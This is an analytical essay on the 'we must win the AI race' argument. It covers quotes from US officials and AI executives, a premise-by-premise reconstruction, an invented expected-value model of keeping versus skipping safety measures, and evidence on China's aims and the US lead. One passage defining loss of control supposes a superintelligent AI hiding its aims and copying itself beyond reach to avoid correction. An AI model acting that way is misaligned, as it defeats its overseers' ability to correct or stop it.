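# The argument that "we must win the AI race": how it is used to justify skipping safety measures, and how to judge it

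## What the race argument says and who uses it

Politicians and AI companies often argue that they should weaken, delay or drop a safety measure because keeping it would let a rival get ahead. This is the race argument. By "rival", American politicians usually mean China, while executives may mean another company in the same city. People who make the argument are nearly always weighing consequences. They accept a larger risk from AI now to avoid something worse if the rival wins.

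The most prominent recent example comes from September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further a few days earlier, saying at an event that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, connected Bessent's remark to a fear in Washington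 that Beijing may be catching up.

Neither man rejected safety measures outright. Trump said "we can put guardrails," though he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said the things they predict won't happen. In a post the next day, reproduced in Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (2026), he wrote that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs, that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that only China is happy about the opposition to AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but didn't want America to lose its edge. People who use the race argument rank safety below keeping the lead, though they rarely call it worthless, and that ranking affects decisions about particular measures.

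### What the terms mean

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its lead is how much time it is ahead of its nearest rival. People use the term the same way for countries.

A safety measure is anything that makes an AI system less dangerous but takes time or money, or limits what the system can do. Companies take some of these measures themselves, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, monitoring it afterwards, or delaying the release until they have fixed a problem. Others would come from the state or from an agreement between companies. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) surveys the ideas under discussion in Washington. They include a "kill switch" that would let a company turn off all its products, independent evaluators who work inside the company, more openness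 about how the products work and, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a pause until Congress can create an oversight agency. These measures would affect a country's lead very differently. Independent evaluators might barely reduce it, while a pause that the rival ignores could eliminate it. So it is hard to assess the claim that "regulation" will let China win unless the speaker says which regulation they mean.

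Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people cannot stop them. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than programming its aims directly, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. The worry is that they will get this wrong. They can retrain a weak system or switch it off, but one much cleverer than its makers might anticipate the correction and hide its aims, or copy itself somewhere they can't reach.

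Some people who hold this worry work, or recently worked, at frontier developers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told reporters that the companies are building a mind "without understanding what it wants." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is his personal estimate, but his job gives him good reason to know the state of the work.

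### Three versions of the argument

Speakers tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

In the national version of the argument, a rival state must not win the AI race. Bessent made this case at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026: "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that Bessent placed this risk above concerns over safety or lost jobs. Phillips quotes Senator Ted Cruz making the argument more bluntly: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots."

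In the corporate version of the argument, a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones. Altman made an early version of this case in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, before they founded OpenAI. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." In the same email he promised to support all regulation, so he was not using the argument to oppose rules. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its own existence in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It said that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A company that believes this will find it hard to adopt any measure that would make it fall behind.

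The humanitarian version of the argument is that slowing AI down would let people die whom AI could have saved. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing the AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder." On this view, a year's delay in a system that could cure cancer has victims, even though nobody can name them, and a regulator who counts only the harms of going too fast ignores those deaths.

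It matters which version a speaker is using, because an argument for one often doesn't support another. A Chinese cure for cancer would save as many patients as an American one, so the humanitarian version gives no reason to care who wins. The national version gives Anthropic no reason to beat OpenAI, since both are American. Executives use the national version anyway. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with other American developers, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," which Rendall and colleagues cite as part of the race narrative.

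The versions can also conflict. David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives who wanted a slowdown that they set the pace. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes his post, which said the easiest way not to build superintelligence is "for you to agree not to ..." That is a fair reply to a company that says its competitors leave it no choice. But if all the American companies followed this advice, the lead over China that Trump wants to keep would presumably shrink.

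### How the national version became American policy

The fullest statement of the national version is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a series of essays from June 2024. After OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) and launched it alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore had a financial stake in the technology, though that doesn't affect whether his reasoning is sound.

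Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. With superintelligence, billions of automated scientists would work on weapons and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as great an advantage as the coalition had in Iraq, and he thinks it would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. If AI systems improve their successors very fast, a lead of months could be enough.

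Aschenbrenner then asks what a dictatorship would do with such power. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn on them. Robots that obey one leader perfectly would remove that danger, and with it nearly everything that has ended dictatorships. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to preserve societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. Because this reasoning doesn't assume that American values are the right ones, a reader who thinks poorly of American conduct abroad could accept it.

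Aschenbrenner gives safety as a reason for wanting the lead. He expects that the developers of superintelligence may have to stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. A country two years ahead could do this, but he thinks one only two months ahead would almost certainly race on without any caution. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful," because each side would gain so much by breaking it and would fear that the other was about to. The remaining hope, in his view, is for democracies to build up a healthy lead and "cash in" parts of it when safety requires. A politician who treats the lead as a reason never to slow down leaves out the part of this argument that calls for using the lead to slow down.

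Five months later, the national version of the argument gained official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Commission described AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task." This was only a recommendation, but it made "racing" a stated goal in a government document. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover," with the government working through contracts with AI companies. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report described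 the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying by field.

Vice President JD Vance took the position abroad at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where he told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also gave reasons other than competition with a rival. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or protect the company from competitors. He added that some safety concerns still mattered.

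On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan. Rendall and colleagues single out the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send certain funds, which gave states a financial reason to regulate the industry lightly. It thus applied the race argument to actual safety measures, namely state laws. But its drafters evidently thought some safety work was compatible with speed, since the plan also called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for government testing of the most capable models for national security risks.

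By 2026 Bessent was defending a version of the policy that left more room for safety. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* credits him with steering the administration away from a hands-off approach after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears for the banking system. He described the task as "a very difficult calculus, in terms of innovation and safety," with the aim of keeping the American lead. He argued that this lead makes safety rules possible. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he told CNBC in May that China would not be discussing AI if it were ahead, and that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world." Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that in September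 Bessent proposed such a system to Chinese officials but left chip export controls out of the offer. By October, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), he was criticizing "alarmism" while granting that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. His explanation of why China agreed to talk may be right, but he is an interested party interpreting the other side's motives. China's foreign ministry had said in May that the two countries needed to work together because both are leading AI powers.

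### The Chinese reply

Beijing officially responded to the September debate on 14 September. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" will only hamper global AI governance and serve no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo was answering a question about Amodei's essay, which called for both a slowdown and continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. He was not replying to Trump or Bessent, though his criticism could also apply to them.

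*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, argued that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks of AI disappear. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the newspaper that the wish to contain China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in American policy. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington sought it while restricting China's access to computing power.

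China has an interest in ending the chip restrictions, and Guo called for joint development of AI without offering to slow any of it down. But the point about shared risk doesn't depend on who makes it. A system that escapes its makers' control puts everyone at risk, even if its makers are American.

### Two ways to judge a trade of this kind

When Bessent speaks of a calculus, he is reasoning as a consequentialist, someone who holds that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of this view, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's equally wherever they live. A minister who weighs consequences only for Americans is a consequentialist on that question, but not a utilitarian.

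Other moral views include constraints, limits on what one may do to people even when breaking them would bring better results. Suppose a company could finish a vaccine a year early by secretly testing it on a town. The test will probably kill some of the residents, and the early vaccine will save many more people elsewhere. A utilitarian has to add up the deaths on both sides, along with side effects such as the loss of public trust if the secret comes out. The sum may well come out against the test, but if it comes out in favour, the company should go ahead. Someone who accepts a constraint against using people in this way will say that the company may not do it, and that the number of lives saved doesn't change this. (Many who hold such views would make an exception if the numbers were extreme enough.)

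Andreessen's talk of murder implicitly treats failing to save someone as equivalent to killing them. Most people who believe in moral constraints think killing is worse, so they judge a regulator who delays a cure differently from a company whose product kills. A utilitarian sees no intrinsic moral difference between the two if the outcomes are the same. The national version of the argument is less tied to one theory. Its defenders can argue for it by adding up harms and benefits, as Bessent does, or by saying that a government has a duty to protect its citizens from foreign domination. Those who appeal to duty must still justify the government's decision to expose people, both citizens and foreigners, to the risk of losing control of AI in order to provide that protection.

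## Set the argument out as premises and a sum

People who make the race argument usually give only a sentence or two of it. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that any policy slowing American model releases, "even by a month," could put American leadership at significant risk while foreign models race ahead. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary by Geoffrey Douglas, quotes that sentence alongside Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" in arguing against Amodei's slowdown. Getting from remarks like these to a decision about a particular safety measure takes seven premises:

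1. There is a race. A rival is trying to build the same kind of AI, and a lot depends on who builds it first.
2. Losing the race would be very bad.
3. This safety measure costs speed.
4. That speed changes who wins, or at least changes the odds.
5. The danger added by skipping the measure is smaller than the harm of losing that skipping it helps to avoid.
6. No third option, such as an agreement to slow down together, would be better.
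7. Nothing forbids taking the risk.

Together, the seven premises imply that we should skip the measure. If any of them is false, the speaker needs a different argument.

In this sentence, Zuckerberg addresses the lost speed and its effect on the race. He assumes that losing would be very bad and doesn't address how much danger a month of extra testing might remove. Douglas does argue for the premise about third options. He objects that Amodei's plan requires the United States to hold back before it can know that China will do the same. He also thinks nuclear arms control is a poor model because an AI system, unlike a warhead, can do both peaceful and military work.

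*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophy paper that rejects racing, reconstructs the argument and finds a similar gap between the race and the measure. It lists four assumptions behind the argument: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors don't will have a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning enough power to take control over everyone else; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing already or probably will. All four are about the race and its stakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore write that a country which accepts them should avoid slowing itself down "absent other overwhelming opposing reasons." The danger of the technology, the chance of an agreement and any moral limit on taking risks count only as opposing reasons of that kind.

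The last premise is the one that speakers most often leave unsaid. A consequentialist has no need to state it, and someone who is used to thinking in costs and benefits can assume it without noticing. It is easier to notice in a case like the secret vaccine test, where most people would ask whether the company may do such a thing before they looked at any forecast of lives saved. (Whether a constraint of this kind applies to AI is a question of its own.)

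### Why "we must stay ahead" is not enough

Many people accept that there is a race and that losing it would be terrible, and still want safety measures. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that the United States must take "decisive action" to prevail. In the same testimony, he called winning necessary but not sufficient, since the country also has to deal with the risks of what it is building. These positions are consistent because "We must stay ahead" states a goal, which only counts against a measure that would stop us from reaching it.

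SB 53, a California law, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei, who supported the law, says he has heard the argument that state rules could slow the American industry and let China take the lead. For that to be true of SB 53, writing and publishing a protocol would have to delay the models of companies this large long enough to affect who leads. A patchwork of fifty state laws might cause such a delay, but that is a separate argument and needs its own support.

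Even an outright delay may shorten the lead by less than its own length. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks while other research continued would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland suspects is a little too low. A rule that made companies wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research would be a third as long, but applied throughout the period of fastest progress, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates come from a model and are very uncertain, but they show why the premise about speed needs a separate estimate for each measure.

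Opponents of a measure can supply the missing steps. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, starts from Trump's slogan and ends by rejecting Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the labs and checkpoints before release. He argues that one way to win is to own the open-weight models (models anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads there, and that a rule that someone must always be in charge of a model would keep American companies from catching up. Readers can check this argument because it concerns a specific measure and way of winning. But it doesn't count against evaluators at a company that was never going to release its model openly. For that, Leavy needs the separate claim that evaluators would delay superintelligence.

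### The sum

The premise that compares the added danger with the harm of losing needs at least rough numbers. The usual tool is expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose there are two sides, ours and the rival's, and one of them finishes first. The winner then either keeps control of what it has built or causes a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that our side finishes first. Let d be the chance of catastrophe if we do, and r the chance of catastrophe if the rival does. A is the value of a safe win by our side and B the value of a safe win by the rival. A catastrophe counts as 0. The expected value is then

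V = p(1 − d)A + (1 − p)(1 − r)B

The first half is the chance that we win and avoid catastrophe, multiplied by what that is worth. The second half is the same product for the rival. The catastrophes drop out because their value is zero. Only the ratio of A to B matters for the choice, so we can set A at 100. B then depends heavily on whose welfare the two numbers measure, which the formula doesn't specify.

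The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose A is 100 and B is 40, so that a safe win by the rival is much worse than a safe win by us but much better than a catastrophe. Suppose also that the rival is careless, with r at 0.20. If we keep the safety measure, we have a 70% chance of finishing first and, if we do, a 5% chance of catastrophe. If we skip it, those chances rise to 80% and 12%.

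Keep: 0.70 × 0.95 × 100 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 40 = 66.5 + 9.6 = 76.1

Skip: 0.80 × 0.88 × 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 × 40 = 70.4 + 6.4 = 76.8

Skipping the measure comes out ahead by 0.7. It helps to see what has happened to the chance of each outcome:

| Outcome | Keep the measure | Skip the measure |
|---|---|---|
| We finish first, safely | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| The rival finishes first, safely | 24.0% | 16.0% |
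| We finish first and cause a catastrophe | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| The rival finishes first and causes a catastrophe | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Skipping the measure improves our odds of winning, but it raises the total chance of catastrophe from 9.5% to 13.6%, even though the rival is still more dangerous than we are (20% against 12%). Speakers therefore can't justify skipping it here by saying, as they often do, that the world will be safer if the more careful side wins. The case for skipping the measure has to rest entirely on how much better it would be for us to win without a catastrophe than for the rival to do so.

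Katja Grace, an AI researcher writing in Time in May 2023, compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown everyone, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. He is right about Bob, but the ice is still more likely to break if he sprints.

### How little it takes to reverse the answer

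The break-even risk is the level of d at which skipping the measure and keeping it have the same expected value. Skipping it raises our chance of winning by ten percentage points. A win by us is worth 95 if we kept the measure, and a win by the rival is worth 32 on average, allowing for the rival's carelessness, so the gain is 0.10 × (95 − 32), or 6.3. Skipping also adds seven points of catastrophe risk in the 80% of cases where we win, a loss of 0.80 × 0.07 × 100, or 5.6. The gain and loss would be equal if the extra risk were about 7.9 points, so the break-even risk is about 12.9%.

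In general, if d₀ is the risk with the measure in place, p₁ the chance of winning without it, and Δp the amount by which skipping it raises that chance, then

break-even d = d₀ + (Δp ÷ p₁) × [(1 − d₀) − (1 − r)B ÷ A]

An official should therefore skip the measure if they put the risk at 12%, but keep it if they put it at 13%. Nobody can estimate this risk to within one percentage point, and AI researchers' estimates differ too widely to settle the choice. When Grace surveyed more than 550 of them in 2022, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction.

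The answer also depends on the value of B. If a safe win by the rival is worth more than about 49, instead of 40, we should keep the measure. As the table shows, skipping it replaces eight percentage points of safe wins by the rival with 3.9 points of safe wins by us and 4.1 points of catastrophe. Skipping therefore makes sense only for someone who prefers a roughly even chance of the best or the worst outcome to a safe win by the rival.

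The result also depends on how much skipping the measure raises p, our chance of winning. If p rises only to 0.75, the expected value is 74.0, and we should keep the measure. In this example, skipping the measure has to raise p by almost nine percentage points before it becomes the better choice. A politician who says that a rule "could" lose us the lead has not said whether the effect is that large.

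The rival's carelessness has little effect on the break-even risk. If r rose from 0.20 to 1, so that a win by the rival meant certain catastrophe, the break-even risk would rise only from 12.9% to about 16.9%. Speakers who dwell on how reckless China or another company would be are therefore often arguing about a number that has little effect on the choice. To justify accepting a much higher risk, they have to hold that a safe win by the rival would be worse than a catastrophe, which makes B negative. Some people think this. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang recalled the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. They warned that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

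The example is close because the measure I described lowers our chance of winning only moderately. Suppose instead that a long pause, which the rival ignores, cuts our chance from 80% to 40%. With the other numbers unchanged, the pause is worth 57.2 and carrying on is worth 76.8. The break-even risk is then about 36%, and small errors in the estimates won't change the answer. Now suppose that skipping a modest testing requirement raises our chance of winning from 70% to 72%. The break-even risk is then just under 7%, so skipping the requirement is worthwhile only if it adds less than two points of risk. The race argument is therefore much stronger against the pause than against the testing requirement.

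### Slowing down by as much as the lead

A more moderate version of the argument allows a side to slow down, but only by as much as its lead. The best-known recent statement of it is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and thought they could coordinate this without giving up the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out Amodei's limit, which is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, because beyond that point those projects could pull ahead.

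The rule follows from the same sum. Suppose we are certain that we are L months ahead. If a safety measure delays us by less than L, we still finish first, so it doesn't change p. Skipping the measure then gains nothing, and the break-even risk is the risk we had with the measure in place. Within that lead, any month of safety work that lowers d is worth doing. Once the delay goes past L, the rival finishes first, and the value in the example falls from 95 to 32. So we should continue safety work until the delay reaches L.

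This rule supports racing less than it seems to. It requires a country that is ahead to use its lead for safety work, as long as the extra time really does make its AI safer. A country that is a year ahead and drops a safety measure that would have delayed it by two months takes on extra risk for no benefit.

Whether extra time does that is one of the main disagreements among people who want to slow down. Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would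 pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal. He would fall back on going as slowly as possible without losing only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

Their disagreement also affects whether "and no more" is right. That limit makes sense only if finishing first is still better than letting the rival win, even when we have spent our whole lead and our AI is not yet safe. With the example's numbers, finishing first is better unless our own risk is still above 68%. Someone who believes that nobody will know how to control superintelligence for a decade might put our risk higher than that, and should then prefer to lose.

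The rule also assumes that we know how long the lead is. Suppose officials think it is between two and ten months, with every length in that range equally likely. A two-month delay carries no risk of losing the race, but a third month gives the rival a one-in-eight chance of finishing first. If the risk of catastrophe is 12% after two months of safety work, the third month is worth taking only if it lowers that risk to 4% or less. If officials slowed down by six months, the middle of the range, they would have an even chance of losing. Uncertainty about the lead is therefore a reason to be more cautious about slowing down. Officials may use the months they are sure they have, but should delay further only if doing so greatly improves safety.

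It is also unclear what to measure. Bauschard asks "lead in what?", since one country could have the best model while another has better robots or uses AI in more of its factories. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, by Avi Parrack (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American lead over China at a few months in research progress but about nine to one in computing power, which Parrack treats as a lead of several years. Computing power lets a country run more experiments and put more AI systems to work on research. He estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. If he is right, the United States could use up its few months and still keep pace with China using only part of its computing power, so the limit would be much looser than a count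 of months suggests.

A further assumption is that the lead shrinks by one month for every month of delay. It may shrink faster, because a rival can steal a model or train its own on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight in these ways, and he counts time to improve security as a reason to slow down. But if other countries' models improve partly by copying American ones, slowing frontier development in America would slow them as well. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that coordination among American labs might then slow AI everywhere while preserving their lead, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. If this is even partly true, a month's delay would shorten the lead by less than a month.

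Governments can also change the length of the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include extending the lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks." On this approach, export controls on chips should accompany a slowdown at home, because they create the time needed to slow down.

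An American developer may be well ahead of China but only weeks ahead of the next American developer, so it could follow the rule exactly and hardly slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies were asking the government to step in because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted the same rules for everyone at the same time, with someone to verify compliance. The moderate version therefore gives a government much more room to slow the industry than it gives any one company to slow itself.

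### What the sum leaves out

The sum only compares keeping the measure with skipping it, so it can't show that either is the best option. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib illustrate this with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, may as well run. If both start at mile zero and can only win or lose, both should run as fast as they can. But if they can agree to cancel the race, they obviously should. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the closer two countries are in the race, the more reason they have to cooperate. They add that this could change if small leads grow into large ones, since each step ahead would then be worth more than the last. Their footrace also leaves out the danger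 of running itself. If sprinting might give the leader a heart attack, he should walk, because with a lead of nine and a half miles he would still win.

An agreement would add a third line to the sum. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both sides agree to take more care, so that d falls to 0.03 and r to 0.10 while p stays at 0.70. The expected value is 78.7, which is better than skipping the measure. But if the rival cheats, and by the time we notice, our chance of winning has dropped to 60%, with d at 0.05 and r back at 0.20, the value is only 69.8. The agreement beats skipping the measure if we are at least 79% confident that it will hold. This is why Amodei, as The Patriot Post reports, wants any international agreement to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic. Verification raises the chance that the agreement holds, and a narrow agreement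 does less damage if it fails. Distrust of China is a reason to put that chance below 79%, which may well be right, but distrust alone doesn't show that every possible agreement would fail this test.

The sum also holds the rival's behaviour fixed. If we skip the measure and the rival responds by dropping one of its own, our advantage may disappear while the danger remains. With p back at 0.70, d at 0.12 and r up to 0.30, the expected value is 70.0, well below the 76.1 from keeping the measure. The rival could also become safer because of what we do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the view that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. If keeping the measure and sharing what we learned from it cut r from 20% to 14%, that alone would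 make keeping it the better choice in the original example.

Finally, the sum doesn't depend on who causes a catastrophe or whether the victims agreed to the risk. By skipping the measure, our side raises the chance that it will cause a catastrophe from 3.5% to 9.6%, and lowers the chance that the rival will cause one from 6% to 4%. The formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero, so each percentage point we add to our own risk is exactly offset by a point removed from the rival's. A person who believes in constraints won't accept that exchange. They will ask what entitles us to nearly triple the risk we impose on everyone else, and a better value for B would not answer that question.

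## Check that there is a race and that winning would settle it

The calculation assumes that two sides are building the same thing and that a great deal depends on who finishes first. A reader can check both assumptions against evidence before arguing about any other number in it.

### What each country is trying to build

The leading American companies say they want to build AGI and then superintelligence. The American government's aim is less clear. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China partly because officials thought AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. The Trump administration kept talking about a race, but some of its officials doubted that reasoning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively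 proven wrong." David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack." The government has also let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first. They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who concludes that American-linked actors created and spread nearly all of the story that China is racing. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers didn't expect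 AGI soon, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The state mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy so that China could rely less on low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan-type project, and thought the real race to AGI was between American companies.

Official documents fit this account. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan of March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." It also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state AGI programme on the Silicon Valley model would probably require.

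These sources are less independent than they look, because the Transformer article's author has written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite his work. Published plans are also weak evidence about secret ones. For example, nobody could have learned of the Manhattan Project from Franklin Roosevelt's published budgets.

The best evidence that there is a race comes from Chinese companies. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though Transformer notes that they spend far less on it than American companies do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese officials also seem to take very powerful AI more seriously than they did in 2025. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing's AI safety framework of September 2026 lists loss of control as a risk,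 which officials would have had little reason to add if they thought such systems were remote. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments both see the competition as decisive for military, technological and economic power.

There is a race in the sense that Chinese companies are trying to build the best models they can, but the evidence that the Chinese state is rushing to build superintelligence is weak. The companies' efforts are still a reason against a long American pause, because a company a few months behind wouldn't need to rush to overtake one that had stopped. But those efforts don't show that China would refuse any agreement, or that America would lose its lead by spending a few weeks on testing.

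### How far ahead the United States is

Volz and Metz reported in September 2026 that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

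Other reports suggest that hardly any lead remains. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed," with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a percentage and a number of months measure different things. To get its eight months, CAISI treated AI models like students sitting an exam. It collected the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, and assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

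chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, plotted each country's best released models by date, and drew a trend line for each country. The lead is how much later the Chinese line reaches a given level of ability.

A percentage gap compares scores at a single moment, and it shrinks when a test gets too easy for the models being compared. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a well-known set of advanced science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Someone who saw only the science scores would think the two models were nearly equal.

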